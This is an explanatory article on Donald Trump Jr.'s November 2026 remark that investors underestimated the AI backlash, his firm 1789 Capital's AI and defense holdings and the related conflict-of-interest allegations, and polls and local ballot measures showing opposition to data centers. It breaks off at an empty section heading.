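# Donald Trump Jr.'s remark that investors underestimated the AI backlash

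## What did Donald Trump Jr. say about investors and the AI backlash?

Donald Trump Jr. appeared to agree that investors had underestimated the political opposition to artificial intelligence (AI) when Axios journalist Dan Primack asked him about it on November 17, 2026. He said that much of the opposition was "manufactured" but still real, and that the founders of the largest AI companies were poor advocates for their industry. Trump Jr., President Donald Trump's eldest son, is a partner in the investment firm 1789 Capital. Primack was interviewing him and Omeed Malik, who co-founded the firm, at the BFD summit, an annual Axios event, in New York. Avery Lotz (2026) reported the conversation for Axios that evening in *Donald Trump Jr. signals investors underestimated AI pushback*.

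Two weeks before Trump Jr. made the remark, Americans had voted in midterm elections and rejected data centers nearly everywhere they were on the ballot. The president had defended data centers throughout the campaign. Trump Jr. was therefore speaking as an investor about a movement that had just beaten his father's side.

### The speaker

Trump Jr. holds no government office, and his political influence is informal. He championed JD Vance as his father's running mate and helped keep Mike Pompeo, a former secretary of state, out of the cabinet, according to unnamed sources in KSL's *Asked if he would run for president*. In Axios' *Donald Trump Jr. moves to be MAGA's new kingmaker* (2024), the Republican strategist Alex Bruesewitz said the party's candidates want Trump Jr.'s endorsement more than anyone's except his father's.

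His career in venture capital, the business of buying stakes in young companies, is more recent. He joined 1789 Capital within days of the 2024 election. At the time, Fortune (2024) described it as a boutique firm that invested almost entirely in products and services for conservative customers. Malik had launched it under the label "anti woke." The firm has since grown from managing a few hundred million dollars to billions.

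### Data centers and the opposition to them

A data center is a building full of computers that store information and run online services. Much of that work has little to do with AI. Industry officials say that cloud computing, or renting out storage and processing power over the internet, is still the main use of American data centers, according to the Associated Press story *Trump seeks to penalize US companies that build AI data centers abroad*, published by WFTV. But AI is an important reason companies are building so many new ones.

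AI models take computing power both to train and to use. To train a model, a developer runs huge quantities of text, images or code through it and adjusts its internal numbers a little each time, which can occupy tens of thousands of specialized chips for months. Once customers start using the model, every answer takes more computing. Developers have found fairly consistently that more computing yields better models, so companies that want to keep their models among the best have a reason to build large data centers early. The chips turn nearly all of their electricity into heat, and the systems that cool them often use water. Developers measure a planned site's capacity in gigawatts, or billions of watts. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

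President Trump wants data centers because of competition with China. He told reporters on November 20 that the United States leads in AI, China comes second, and "there really is no third place," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump says he'll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers in other countries* (2026).

A good part of the dispute is about what a town gets in return for a data center. Construction brings work, though often to large contractors from elsewhere, and the finished building needs few people. Fortune (2026), citing the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, put the long-term local employment of a typical data center at fewer than 200 jobs. It also reported that Virginia, the country's largest data center market, gets one permanent job for every $54 million invested. Across the broader economy, $1 million of investment supports 17 jobs on average. Taken literally, these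 figures mean that ordinary investment creates about 900 times as many jobs per dollar. The real gap is probably smaller, because permanent data center jobs and jobs that investment "supports" may not be counted the same way. But few people dispute that data centers employ small staffs for their cost. At least 10 states each lose more than $100 million a year in revenue through the tax breaks they use to attract these projects.

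Some communities benefit from data centers. TechRadar's *Trump warns communities opposed to data centers are "making a mistake"* cites a 4,000-acre Meta campus where, according to the company, tax revenue funded bonuses of up to $50,000 for local teachers. Meta had received $3.3 billion in tax exemptions for the same site. The Associated Press found that most economists agree with the president that the construction boom helps the American economy, though with caveats.

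The term "AI backlash" covers public and political opposition to AI companies, their products and their data centers. A person can hold one of these objections without the others. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may oppose a nearby data center because of electricity prices, the water supply, noise, or exhaust from the gas turbines that some developers install to power their sites. People who live far from any data center may fear for their jobs, think AI is moving too fast, or distrust the people who run the companies.

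During the summer of 2026 these complaints became an election issue. Scattered local disputes were turning into a bipartisan national movement, according to Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026), and candidates of both parties were backing away from projects that their own leaders had courted. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) gives examples from both parties. Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat, attacked "predatory developers" and set out restrictions that would give municipalities more say. In Wisconsin, Tom Tiffany, the Republican nominee for governor and a close ally of the president, ran advertisements against his Democratic opponent for suggesting that the state could become a global AI data hub. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, said that data centers "got the backlash they deserve."

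President Trump, by contrast, defended data centers. "If we kill the Golden Goose, you will only have yourselves to blame," he warned in August, a line that Basu (2026), in *Let data reign*, reported as part of a campaign by Trump and AI investors to save the data centers. He told another interviewer that communities that turned them down were making a mistake because the centers brought jobs and money. In November, voters rejected data center plans in 40 of 41 ballot measures, most of them held by towns and counties, according to an Al Jazeera count cited by Stan (2026) in The Next Web article *Trump Jr says investors underestimated the AI backlash*. Dozens of the measures imposed a temporary halt on approving or building data centers.

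### The exchange

Axios first reported the interview as breaking news and noted that it would update the story. That version quotes Trump Jr. several times but omits Primack's question about investors and Trump Jr.'s answer. Lotz wrote only that Trump Jr. "signaled" that investors had underestimated the pushback. Stan's article, published the next morning, includes both the question and the answer. She credited Axios, so she was presumably working from a fuller version.

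By her account, Primack asked whether investors, or Trump Jr. personally, had underestimated the populist pushback. Trump Jr. replied, in Stan's paraphrase, that he thought "they had seen that very clearly."

The familiar version of the remark, that investors underestimated the AI backlash, paraphrases Trump Jr.'s reply to a proposition from Primack. The wording also became firmer between Axios's headline, which used "signals," and The Next Web's, which used "tells," although the first sentence of The Next Web's article kept "signalled." The word "backlash" also comes from The Next Web's headline, where Axios had written "pushback."

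The reply is less clear than either headline. Stan reports it in indirect speech, so "they" could stand for an original "they" or "we." If Trump Jr. said "we," he may have been counting himself among the people who got it wrong. He may also have been using the loose "we" of someone commenting on the news, as in "we've all seen that." Primack asked about both investors in general and Trump Jr. in particular, so Trump Jr. could say yes without specifying which he meant. The difference affects how strong the remark is as evidence. A venture investor who admits that he misjudged a risk is reporting something he knows firsthand, and doing some harm to his reputation, whereas a remark about only other investors would be his opinion of them.

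It is also unclear what "that" refers to. Axios evidently took it to mean the underestimating, so that Trump Jr. was saying events had made it plain that investors were wrong. The sentence could also mean that investors had by now seen the pushback very clearly, which would describe what they know today without admitting a mistake. Axios's reading is more likely, because its own journalist asked the question and because Trump Jr.'s other remarks, that the opposition was real and that founders had made a poor case, fit an industry that had misjudged the opposition.

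The claim is vague on either reading. He doesn't specify which investors he meant in either account. Venture funds, shareholders in the big technology companies and lenders who finance construction all have money in AI, and local opposition would hurt each of them differently. He also didn't estimate the size of the mistake, in dollars or in delayed projects.

He was more definite about where the opposition comes from. He said "a lot of" it "is manufactured," then added, "that doesn't mean it's not real." In politics the accusation usually refers to astroturfing, which is paid or centrally directed campaigning disguised as spontaneous local action. Both parts of his statement can be true, because an organized campaign may pay for signs and mailers and still reach residents who were already worried about their electric bills, and their votes count the same whatever prompted them. Neither article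 reports him naming anyone responsible. Stan paraphrased the second part as saying that the opposition was no less real for being manufactured. That goes a little further than his words, which leave open the possibility that the opposition is weaker than it looks.

Trump Jr. spoke at most length about the founders. He said some of the big ones had probably not served themselves well as a marketing department. They were "probably not the best messengers when they basically say," he said, doing an impression, "AI is gonna rule the world, and you should be thrilled about it." He presented the line as a caricature by saying "basically." He also limited his criticism to "some" founders and used "probably" twice, and the published quotations contain no names. He still put part of the blame on the industry, much as Abbott had done, while the president had been scolding the communities.

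He also agreed with Primack's suggestion that anger at data centers reflects a wider worry about AI's growing influence.

His claims, then, were these:

- Investors underestimated the political opposition to AI.
- "A lot of" that opposition "is manufactured."
- It is real nonetheless.
- Some founders of the biggest AI companies are poor messengers for AI.
- Anger at data centers reflects a wider worry about AI.

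Trump Jr.'s statements about manufactured opposition and the founders are in his own words, but the public record has only a secondhand account of his agreement with Primack about investors and the wider worry.

### After the interview

On Friday of that week, November 20, the president returned from a summit in Asia and threatened "tremendous penalties" on American companies that build data centers abroad. The same day, a sell-off in AI shares pulled the S&P 500 down 3.7%. Published accounts of his news conference include no mention of his son's remarks. He responded to the opposition by saying communities should bargain with technology companies for tax breaks, lower utility bills, money for teachers or direct payments to residents. "Make the deal," he said. "They have plenty of money. Take it."

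That advice assumes that people object to data centers because the buildings harm the neighborhood in ways a developer can compensate for. This is hard to reconcile with what Trump Jr. had accepted three days earlier. If people object to data centers as a symbol of AI's influence on jobs and life in general, a lower utility bill doesn't address their complaint, and a town might turn down even a generous offer.

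Trump Jr.'s comments about his firm drew more of a response than his remark about the AI backlash. Axios ran a second article from the interview the same evening, *Trump Jr. denies corruption allegations against venture capital firm* (Lotz, 2026), which reported his answer to critics who see a conflict of interest in his work. He rejected the idea that he should "sit in a corner, suck my thumb, and wait" until his family had left politics.

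A week later, Democrats in Congress widened an investigation into whether his political influence or government information had helped 1789 Capital grow. For his side, NPR's *Democrats probe whether Trump Jr.-aligned businesses benefit from government access* (2026) cited the Axios interview, in which he told Primack that the timing of his hiring, just after his father's victory, was a coincidence, because he had worked with Malik for years. He also said that he makes it clear to foreign investors that he has nothing to do with government, and that he had probably not spoken to his father in three weeks. Bill Burck, a lawyer for the firm, told NPR that the Democrats had their facts wrong and that the firm had explained this to them in September but received no reply.

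## What stake does he have in AI?

Donald Trump Jr.'s stake in AI comes mainly through 1789 Capital, which owns parts of companies that design AI chips, run data centers and develop AI models. The names of many of these companies are public, but the size of most of the stakes and Trump Jr.'s share of the firm's profits are not.

### The firm

Omeed Malik, a former Bank of America executive, and Christopher Buskirk, the publisher of a conservative website, launched 1789 Capital in 2023 with Rebekah Mercer, a prominent conservative donor. It operates from Palm Beach, Florida, and buys only minority stakes in private American companies, usually for $5 million to $50 million each, according to Reuters' *Trump-linked venture fund 1789 Capital tops US$1 billion in assets* (2025). The partners call this "patriotic capitalism."

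Trump Jr. became a partner at the firm on the weekend after the November 5, 2024 election. It had $150 million to invest at the time, Fortune reported that week, and more than $1 billion by September 2025. Its main fund ended 2025 with $2 billion, and a new fund for Florida real estate had attracted another $1 billion, according to unnamed sources in Fox Business' *Patriotic Trump Jr.-backed firm sees assets soar, rolls out real estate fund*. In May 2026 the firm told the Financial Times that it managed $3.5 billion and hoped to reach $10 billion within a few years, according to a summary of the interview in Financial Express' *How Donald Trump Jr’s firm turned ‘America First’ policy*.

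A venture firm raises most of its money from outside investors, and its partners typically earn an annual fee plus a share of any profit, often about a fifth. These sums are therefore not the partners' own wealth, and the $3.5 billion combines money that clients have put in with gains on the firm's investments. The gains seem to be large. In an August letter to the partners, Representative Jamie Raskin, the Maryland Democrat who is investigating the firm, cited a New York Times report that the main fund had returned roughly 200% by the end of June 2026, about 10 times the average for venture firms founded in the same year. He presented the figure as grounds for suspicion (Raskin, 2026).

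### What it owns in AI

Most of what is known about the AI holdings comes from the Financial Times and Reuters. The amount for Elon Musk's companies comes from Bloomberg, through a TechCrunch article that Liberal.gr republished in Greek as *Τραμπ Τζούνιορ*. The Chinese-language World Journal's *CNN：川普長子的投資公司緊緊跟隨政府政策 業績一路飆升* reports on a CNN investigation, which found that a partner named SpaceX as the firm's largest holding in June 2026.

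| Company | Business | Known details of the investment |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras | AI chips | Bought in 2025, when the company was valued at $8 billion, and again at $23 billion; worth about $60 billion after its stock market debut in May 2026 |
| Groq | AI chips | Held by January 2026; Groq had made a deal with Nvidia in December 2025, reportedly worth about $20 billion |
| Crusoe | Data centers | Bought in the year to May 2026; amount unknown |
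| Reflection AI | AI models | Bought in the year to May 2026; amount unknown |
| xAI and SpaceX | AI models; rockets | More than $50 million in the two together by March 2025 |
| Perplexity | AI search | Held by September 2025; amount unknown |
| Databricks | Data and AI software | Bought in the year to May 2026; amount unknown |

Cerebras is the clearest success. Its value rose more than sevenfold after the firm first bought shares, although new shares issued during that time would have reduced an early investor's gain.

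The firm also backs defense companies that use AI. In June 2025 it invested in Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons, and the following month it invested in Hadrian, which is building factories run by AI and robots. The Anduril stake is often overstated. Another firm led the funding round, which raised $2.5 billion in total, but Truthout's *Trump Has Granted $6B in Contracts to Arms Makers* gave that figure as the size of 1789 Capital's stake. 1789 Capital's total assets were less than half that amount at the time.

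Only part of this portfolio depends on data centers. Crusoe builds them and the chip companies sell to them, so many moratoriums would hurt all three. They would have much less effect on Anduril, the Florida real estate, or the firm's stakes in an e-cigarette maker and a hard seltzer brand.

### What the brothers hold outside the firm

Trump Jr. has some investments of his own. Unusual Machines, a drone parts maker, gave him 200,000 shares when he became an adviser in 2024, according to Popular Information's *Trump Jr.-backed startup receives $620 million Pentagon loan*.

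He and his brother Eric also advise Dominari Holdings, a small investment house in Trump Tower. In early 2025 they helped it launch American Data Centers to build AI infrastructure, according to a September 2026 Guardian article reposted by the Argentine site Formosa Deportiva. That venture is weak evidence of a current stake in AI, because it became American Bitcoin, a cryptocurrency miner, within weeks. The brothers have since committed personal money to other Dominari vehicles, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Daily Beast's *Trump Sons’ New Bid to Cash In on Daddy’s Presidency Exposed*. They have an indirect interest in Powerus, a drone maker, through a Dominari affiliate. Eric alone is chief strategy adviser to Foundation Future Industries, a robotics startup with a $24 million Pentagon contract.

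The president also has millions of dollars invested in technology companies such as Microsoft and Meta, according to Stockton and Slade's *The Data Center Secret in Trump's Financial Disclosures*.

### The conflict-of-interest argument

Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat running for reelection, said in a television interview that 1789 Capital had "invested heavily" in AI labs and data centers. He argued that "the first family has a financial stake in this industry" as a result, and that the president was therefore "compromised." The Daily Beast's *Rising Dem Star Gives Damning One-Word Verdict on Trump* quoted him at length.

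Trump Jr.'s financial stake in AI is well documented. The word "heavily" is harder to check, at least for data centers, because the main accounts of the portfolio name only one data center company, Crusoe, and the size of that stake is unknown. The word "compromised" is an inference. It could mean that the president has a reason to favor the industry, as any father would if his son invested in it, or that he has favored it for that reason, which nobody has shown.

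Four government ethics specialists told Reuters that the arrangement posed a potential conflict of interest, because the administration's contracts and deregulation could raise the value of the firm's holdings and so enrich the president's son. On this view, the incentive is a problem even if no one acts on it.

Raskin goes much further, alleging in his letter "clear violations" of laws against conflicts of interest, insider trading and fraud. But the main federal conflict-of-interest statute exempts the president and doesn't count the investments of an official's adult children. Raskin would need evidence of a favor to show bribery, or of a tip to show insider trading, and he is demanding the firm's records to look for it.

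The best evidence that the White House helped one of the firm's companies has little to do with AI. In August 2025 Vulcan Elements, a North Carolina maker of rare-earth magnets, announced that 1789 Capital had invested. Three months later the Pentagon announced a $620 million loan to the company, which had fewer than 50 employees. ProPublica found in May 2026 that Peter Navarro, a White House adviser and friend of Trump Jr., had requested the loan. A Pentagon official said that dozens of companies were under consideration and that Vulcan's was the only deal a top presidential aide had initiated. Staff finished the review in weeks, though such reviews generally take many months. Estimates of Vulcan's value rose from about $200 million to about $2 billion. ProPublica did not report that Trump Jr. had asked for the loan, and his spokesperson said that he never spoke to Navarro about Vulcan.

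The Pentagon is considering a larger loan to Hadrian of up to $15 billion, nearly twice what the company is worth, according to Faturechi and Davis in *Trump Jr. startup could get $15B Pentagon loan*. The Pentagon disputes the figure and says talks are at an early stage.

The contract totals in the news are less telling than they look, because most of the money went to two companies that would probably have won a great deal of government work anyway. In July 2026 the Washington Post counted at least $3.2 billion in government contracts for 15 companies after funds tied to the two brothers had invested in them, an analysis that appeared in English in Il Foglio's *The defence makes the Trumps rich* (2026). SpaceX and Anduril account for 97% of that money, and the other 13 companies had received $103 million between them. Ten of the 15 had government business before either brother was involved.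 Anduril has held federal contracts since 2019, according to ABC News' *Trump sons' investments have won billions in Pentagon contracts since his election* (2026).

None of this shows that the holdings shape AI policy. The timing suggests the investments followed the policy. President Trump revoked his predecessor's main AI safeguards in January 2025, when 1789 Capital managed about $200 million and had yet to make most of its AI investments. Other explanations for the president's position include competition with China, which his administration cites, and direct lobbying by several powerful people. In May 2026 David Sacks, a technology investor who advises the president, reportedly persuaded him in a last-minute call to drop an order that would have put AI models through extended government review. The president's chief of staff and treasury secretary had spent months negotiating the order.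 The Guardian concluded that it was "not clear" that financial interests were driving the policy.

### The replies

Trump Jr. addressed the suspicion in front of the Axios audience: "I can see what they are saying. It doesn't make it so" (Associated Press, 2026). He also argued that if he were doing what his critics alleged, it would come out almost at once, NPR reported. His lawyer, Alan Garten, said in a statement carried by Hindustan Times' *Pentagon denies favouritism after reports of $15 billion loan* that Trump Jr. is "a private citizen" who has never sought to influence government decisions for his own benefit.

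The firm's lawyers say that its investment strategy predates the administration and that nobody there has discussed its companies' contracts with the government. The firm did not give Raskin the documents he asked for in August, according to CBS News' *Donald Trump Jr.'s venture capital firm rejects House Democrat's accusations* (2026). White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt said in 2025 that neither the president nor his family had ever engaged in conflicts of interest.

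Morgan Stanley, T. Rowe Price and JPMorganChase have also backed Hadrian. That counts in the firm's favor, because it shows that investors without a relative in the White House saw promise in the business too.

Some of Trump Jr.'s own statements make the denials harder to accept. At a business conference in Saudi Arabia in 2025, he told investors that his firm understood what the government wanted because it had helped craft some of the message, CNN reported. A year later he told Axios that he had "nothing to do with government." Accounts of his role in choosing investments also conflict. A spokesperson said in The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Plots Jaw-Dropping Deal for Don Jr.-Backed Firm* that he does not sit on the committee that picks them. But in February 2025 he told the Financial Times that he was very involved in deciding where the fund invested, according to Al-Araby Al-Jadeed's *البنتاغون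 يعقد صفقة ضخمة مع شركة مدعومة من نجل ترامب*. Both could be true if he proposes companies and others vote on them.

Two of the critics worked in Republican White Houses. Richard Painter, George W. Bush's chief ethics lawyer, called Navarro's intervention "corruption we pay for." Ty Cobb, a White House lawyer in Trump's first term, said people had "every right" to suspect "crony capitalism," according to The Daily Beast's *First-Term Trump Lawyer Goes Nuclear on President’s Family*.

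### What the stake does to his remark

If Trump Jr. was counting himself among the investors who underestimated opposition to AI, he was speaking against his own interest, since his firm asks clients to trust its judgment. But the admission did him little harm, because two weeks after the elections, denying that the opposition was strong would have been more embarrassing than conceding it.

His claim that much of the opposition is manufactured deserves more suspicion, because Crusoe and the chip companies benefit if local officials ignore complaints they think outsiders are behind. The claim may still be right, but it needs support from someone with less to gain.

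Trump Jr.'s criticism of AI founders is harder to interpret because it is unclear whom he meant. Musk founded one of the largest AI companies, and his SpaceX, which absorbed xAI in February 2026, was the firm's biggest holding that June, so Trump Jr. was being unusually frank if he meant Musk. He may instead have been criticizing the heads of OpenAI or Anthropic, which compete with a company in his portfolio.

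### A divided party

Trump Jr. also has political reasons to choose his words carefully, because his father's supporters disagree about AI. *From A.I. to Chips, Big Tech Is Getting What It Wants* (Kang, 2025), in the New York Times, reported that the president's alliance with the technology industry was worrying some conservatives. By the following May, more than 60 Trump allies, including his former strategist Steve Bannon and the activists Amy Kremer and Brendan Steinhauser, had signed a letter asking him to require government testing and approval of the most powerful AI models before their release. Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* first reported the letter.

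Humans First, a conservative group, organized the letter. It compares advanced AI to nuclear systems and aviation, where companies need government permission to operate, and objects to "unelected elites" experimenting on the public. The prevailing view in the White House, by contrast, was that the United States would beat China by keeping regulation light and overriding most state AI laws. Even officials who favored testing models had backed away from giving the government a veto.

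Trump Jr. has ties to both camps. He helped found a private club in Washington whose other founding members and co-owners include Sacks, one of the main opponents of new AI rules. His ally Vice President Vance has said that some uses of AI have a "dark energy." Vance also once started a donor network with Buskirk, Trump Jr.'s partner at 1789 Capital. In September, House Republicans joined Democrats in a 417–3 vote to make data centers pay for the grid upgrades they require.

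His comments at the summit would have offended few people on either side. Bannon's allies could hear a Trump acknowledge that the opposition was real and that AI executives were partly to blame. Sacks, who had dismissed warnings about AI as political theater, could agree with his claim that much of the opposition was manufactured. Trump Jr. criticized the founders only for how they talk about AI, which left open whether he agrees with the letter's signatories that the government should be able to block its release.

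## How widespread is the opposition, and is it about data centers or AI itself?

Most Americans oppose building a data center in their area. In most national polls since the spring of 2026, between 57% and 75% of respondents were opposed, and on November 3 voters chose limits in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. When people explain their opposition, they usually mention water, electricity and other effects of the buildings before they mention AI. But worry about AI is about as common as opposition to data centers, and it probably makes people judge the buildings more harshly.

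### Opinion polls

Gallup first asked about data centers in a survey of March 2–18, 2026. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that 71% of adults opposed "the construction of a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence," including 48% who were strongly opposed, while 27% were in favor. When Gallup asked almost the same question about nuclear power plants, 53% were opposed. Opposition to nuclear plants has never passed 63% since Gallup began asking in 2001.

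Heatmap, a news site that covers energy and climate, asked registered voters four times in a year whether they would support a data center near them. In August 2025, 43% were in support and 42% were opposed, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). Opposition reached 51% in February 2026 and 75% in the latest survey, which Embold Research conducted with 2,045 voters on August 8–13. Strong opposition accounted for all of the growth, rising from 24% to 61% over the year, according to *Local Data Centers Face Opposition, New Surveys Show* (2026). Strong support fell from 13% to 4%, TechRadar (2026) reported.

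The totals differ partly because pollsters offer different answer choices. Gallup recorded almost nobody without an opinion. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center let people say they neither supported nor opposed a local data center, and 25% did, while 61% were opposed and 14% in support (*Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*, 2026). Reuters (2026) reported similar results from its June poll with Ipsos, in which 57% opposed a data center in their community and 14% were fine with one nearby. Some of the people who tell Gallup they are "somewhat" opposed would probably choose a neutral answer if they had one.

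One poll found much less opposition. The Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* (2026) describes a July survey by Politico and the polling firm Public First, in which 53% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 33% of Trump's opposed a data center within 3 miles of their home. A data center that close ought to worry people more than one in the vaguer "your area," so the low figures more likely come from the answer options or the sample than from the distance.

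Democrats oppose local data centers more often than Republicans do, but about half of Republicans oppose them too. The table below compares five polls. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (2026) asked how comfortable people would be with a new data center in their area, and the table counts those who answered "not too" or "not at all." Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) asked about people's own communities. The New York Times and Siena University instead asked likely voters about building AI data centers "in the U.S.," according to TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026). That poll's party figures are based on how people voted in 2024.

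| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample | All opposed | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters and Ipsos | June 3–8 | 4,531 people | 57% | About 67% | About 50% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16–July 19 | 1,320 adult citizens | 61% | 69% | 54% |
| Pew Research Center | July 20–August 9 | 10,548 adults | 60% | 68% | 54% |
| Survey in Talking Points Memo | August | 1,000 adults | 65% | 76% | 52% |
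| New York Times and Siena | Early September | 1,503 likely voters | 61% | 75% | 47% |

The parties differ more in intensity. In Gallup's survey, 56% of Democrats were strongly opposed, compared with 39% of Republicans.

Opinion has also shifted quickly in surveys other than Heatmap's. Opposition in the Annenberg surveys rose by 12 percentage points in about four months. Pew found that the share of Americans who think data centers are mostly bad for the environment rose from 39% in January to 54% in August. The share who think they are bad for the quality of life nearby rose from 30% to 49%, and the share who think they are bad for home energy costs rose from 38% to 50%.

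Part of this increase comes from people who only recently heard of data centers. The share of Americans who had never heard of them fell from a quarter in January to 12% in August. Among those who had, the share who consider them bad for the environment rose from about 52% to 61%, and for energy costs from about 51% to 57%, which are smaller increases than the headline figures suggest. The increase for quality of life was still large, from about 40% to 56%.

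It is less clear which party moved more. In Pew's surveys, Republicans' views of data centers' environmental effects worsened slightly more than Democrats' did. But Public First's *The opposition to data centers* (2026) reports that support for data centers fell particularly among Democrats between January and July.

Americans are also uneasy about AI itself. The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research polled 2,140 adults on September 24–28 (IBTimes UK, *Bill O'Reilly Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI*, 2026). It found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said "too fast." Around 8 in 10 adults said it was highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said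 the same of protecting workers.

### The ballot measures

The 41 measures on the November 3 ballot were the largest group of data center votes so far, according to National Law Review (2026). They were spread across 10 states, with 21 in Ohio and seven in Illinois. The only result that favored the industry was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement for industrial projects, including data centers, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, Newsweek, 2026).

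Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections, has a higher count because it covers the whole year. By November 4 it had found at least 50 data center measures on 2026 ballots. Voters had decided 47 of them, 46 in favor of limits (Chen, 2026, *Election results 2026*). In both counts, Harwood is the only community that did not vote for limits. The counts agree if six communities voted before November 3 and all chose limits. Another tracker, Data Centers on the Ballot, had a lower number on election night, with 33 restrictive measures passed or leading and about a dozen uncounted, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*.

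At least three of Ballotpedia's measures had not yet gone to a vote. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) lists a December 1 vote in Arkansas on financing data centers and a December 15 vote in North Dakota on prohibiting them. Neither vote is among the 47.

That article's headline is wrong about what voters approved. It has all 10 states voting to ban data centers, although the article itself counts at least six localities that voted for a ban. The account in Talking Points Memo similarly refers to an "outright ban on data center construction in Ohio." Several Ohio communities passed bans, but the state did not, and a statewide proposal failed to qualify for the 2026 ballot. The measures that voters decided were of several kinds:

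| Kind of limit | Examples from November 3 |
|---|---|
| Ban on new data centers | Granville, Hubbard, Piqua, Upper Sandusky and Urbana in Ohio; one community each in California and Florida |
| Cap on power use | Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury in Ohio, which prohibited data centers that use more than 25 megawatts |
| Ban on heavy water users | A Kansas measure that prohibits data centers using more than 100,000 gallons a day for 10 years, unless another public vote reverses it |
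| Moratorium | A 180-day halt in Maine |
| Public approval | A Wisconsin measure that requires a vote on any development costing more than $450 million |
| Refusal of a site | A Nevada community that voted against allowing data centers in the Eldorado Valley Transfer Area |
| Advisory vote | Communities in Illinois and New Jersey that told officials they did not want data centers |

The most common approach was to cap power use, usually at 25 megawatts, according to the National Law Review. Reports that dozens of the measures were moratoriums are therefore probably wrong.

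A 25-megawatt cap is still a severe limit on AI companies. It allows what the public thinks of as a normal data center but keeps out the giant campuses that the largest technology companies want to build. The difference between a cap and a ban matters a great deal to a town hoping for an ordinary data center, but hardly at all to a developer planning a one-gigawatt campus, which would be 40 times the limit. Critics argue that the threshold has no clear technical basis and relies on outdated figures for the size of an average facility.

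It is also inaccurate to say that 40 measures "passed," as The Week's *Data centers* (2026) does, because voters in some places limited data centers by voting no. The Nevada measure would have allowed data centers, and the New Jersey question and some Illinois questions asked voters to support them. Opponents won whether they had to vote yes or no, so the wording probably didn't decide the results.

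The 40-to-1 score nevertheless exaggerates how united the country is. The places that voted were not a random sample, because a measure reaches the ballot only if somebody cares enough to put it there, and communities that welcome data centers have little reason to hold a vote. The score also gives every place equal weight, regardless of its population or how close the result was. National polls are better evidence of how many Americans are opposed, while the measures better show that opponents will turn out and vote when they have the chance.

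### How much the issue mattered to voters

Most voters did not consider data centers a top issue in the midterms, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026). Yet Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, cite an NBC News exit poll in which 23% of voters said data centers were "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that they were a major factor for more than half of voters. Television networks have long shared their exit polling, so the CBS and NBC figures may come from the same interviews.

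The two findings are compatible because they come from different questions. Voters asked to name the single most important issue will often pick the economy. Voters who rate each issue separately can call the economy, corruption and data centers all major. The 56% therefore shows that most voters considered data centers important, but not that data centers decided many votes. Before the election, a Marquette poll of Wisconsin voters found strong opposition to data centers but less concern about them than about the cost of living, immigration and the economy.

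The sources also disagree about what the exit poll measured. Nazzaro and Frazin say the question was about data centers, while the Free Press Journal says it covered "AI and data centers". If the second description is right, the 56% could include people who were thinking about AI and their jobs and had no view on data centers.

In the research published in Talking Points Memo, opponents of data centers preferred the Democratic candidate for the House by 48% to 25%. They were more likely to support Democrats even after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. Data centers may have won Democrats votes, or people may have adopted the view of the candidates they already liked. In the Times and Siena poll, likely voters trusted Republicans over Democrats to handle data centers by 42% to 40%, so Democrats had no clear advantage on the issue in early September.

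### The reasons people give

Trump Jr. agreed with Primack that anger at data centers reflects a wider worry about AI. Many people are concerned about both. Opposition to data centers and the belief that AI is moving too fast are about equally common, and Democrats and people under 30 are especially likely to hold either view. In the CBS exit poll, voters who thought AI did more harm than good opposed a data center in their community, while those who thought it would help society were more open to one. It is harder to tell whether people oppose data centers because of AI.

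When pollsters ask opponents for their reasons, most answers are about the data centers themselves. In response to an open-ended Gallup question in April, half of opponents mentioned the resources data centers use, including 18% who mentioned water and 18% who mentioned energy. Another 16% cited pollution, including noise. About a fifth mentioned local quality of life, such as traffic or better uses for the land, and a similar share mentioned economic costs such as higher utility bills. Most of the remaining answers were about AI.

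AI itself accounts for a larger but still minor share of the answers in other surveys. In August, 28% of respondents in the Talking Points Memo survey named environmental harm, 15% quality of life, 13% distrust of AI and its industry, and 10% utility costs. In the Times and Siena poll, 32% cited water or the environment as their biggest worry, 21% the effects on local communities and resources, 18% general distrust or dislike of AI, and 10% concerns about AI regulation. Even together, the last two make up little more than a quarter of the answers. Another 9% cited local economies and jobs, which could include some people who fear that AI will replace them.

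Bruce Mehlman, a Washington lobbyist, argues in *Six-Chart Sunday* (2026) that the opposition is about data centers rather than AI itself. For voters, he writes, "it's the water bill, not the robots."

But the answers may understate the role of AI. People asked for a reason tend to give one that comes easily to mind and that others will accept, and a town board can do something about noise or water but very little about AI. In a June survey, the National Security Institute at the University of Virginia avoided part of this problem by asking people to rate a list of factors that included AI development. Its *Data Center Opinion Project* reports that a large majority of both supporters and opponents weighed five or more factors. So a person who tells Gallup "water" may also have AI in mind.

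### Evidence from AI users

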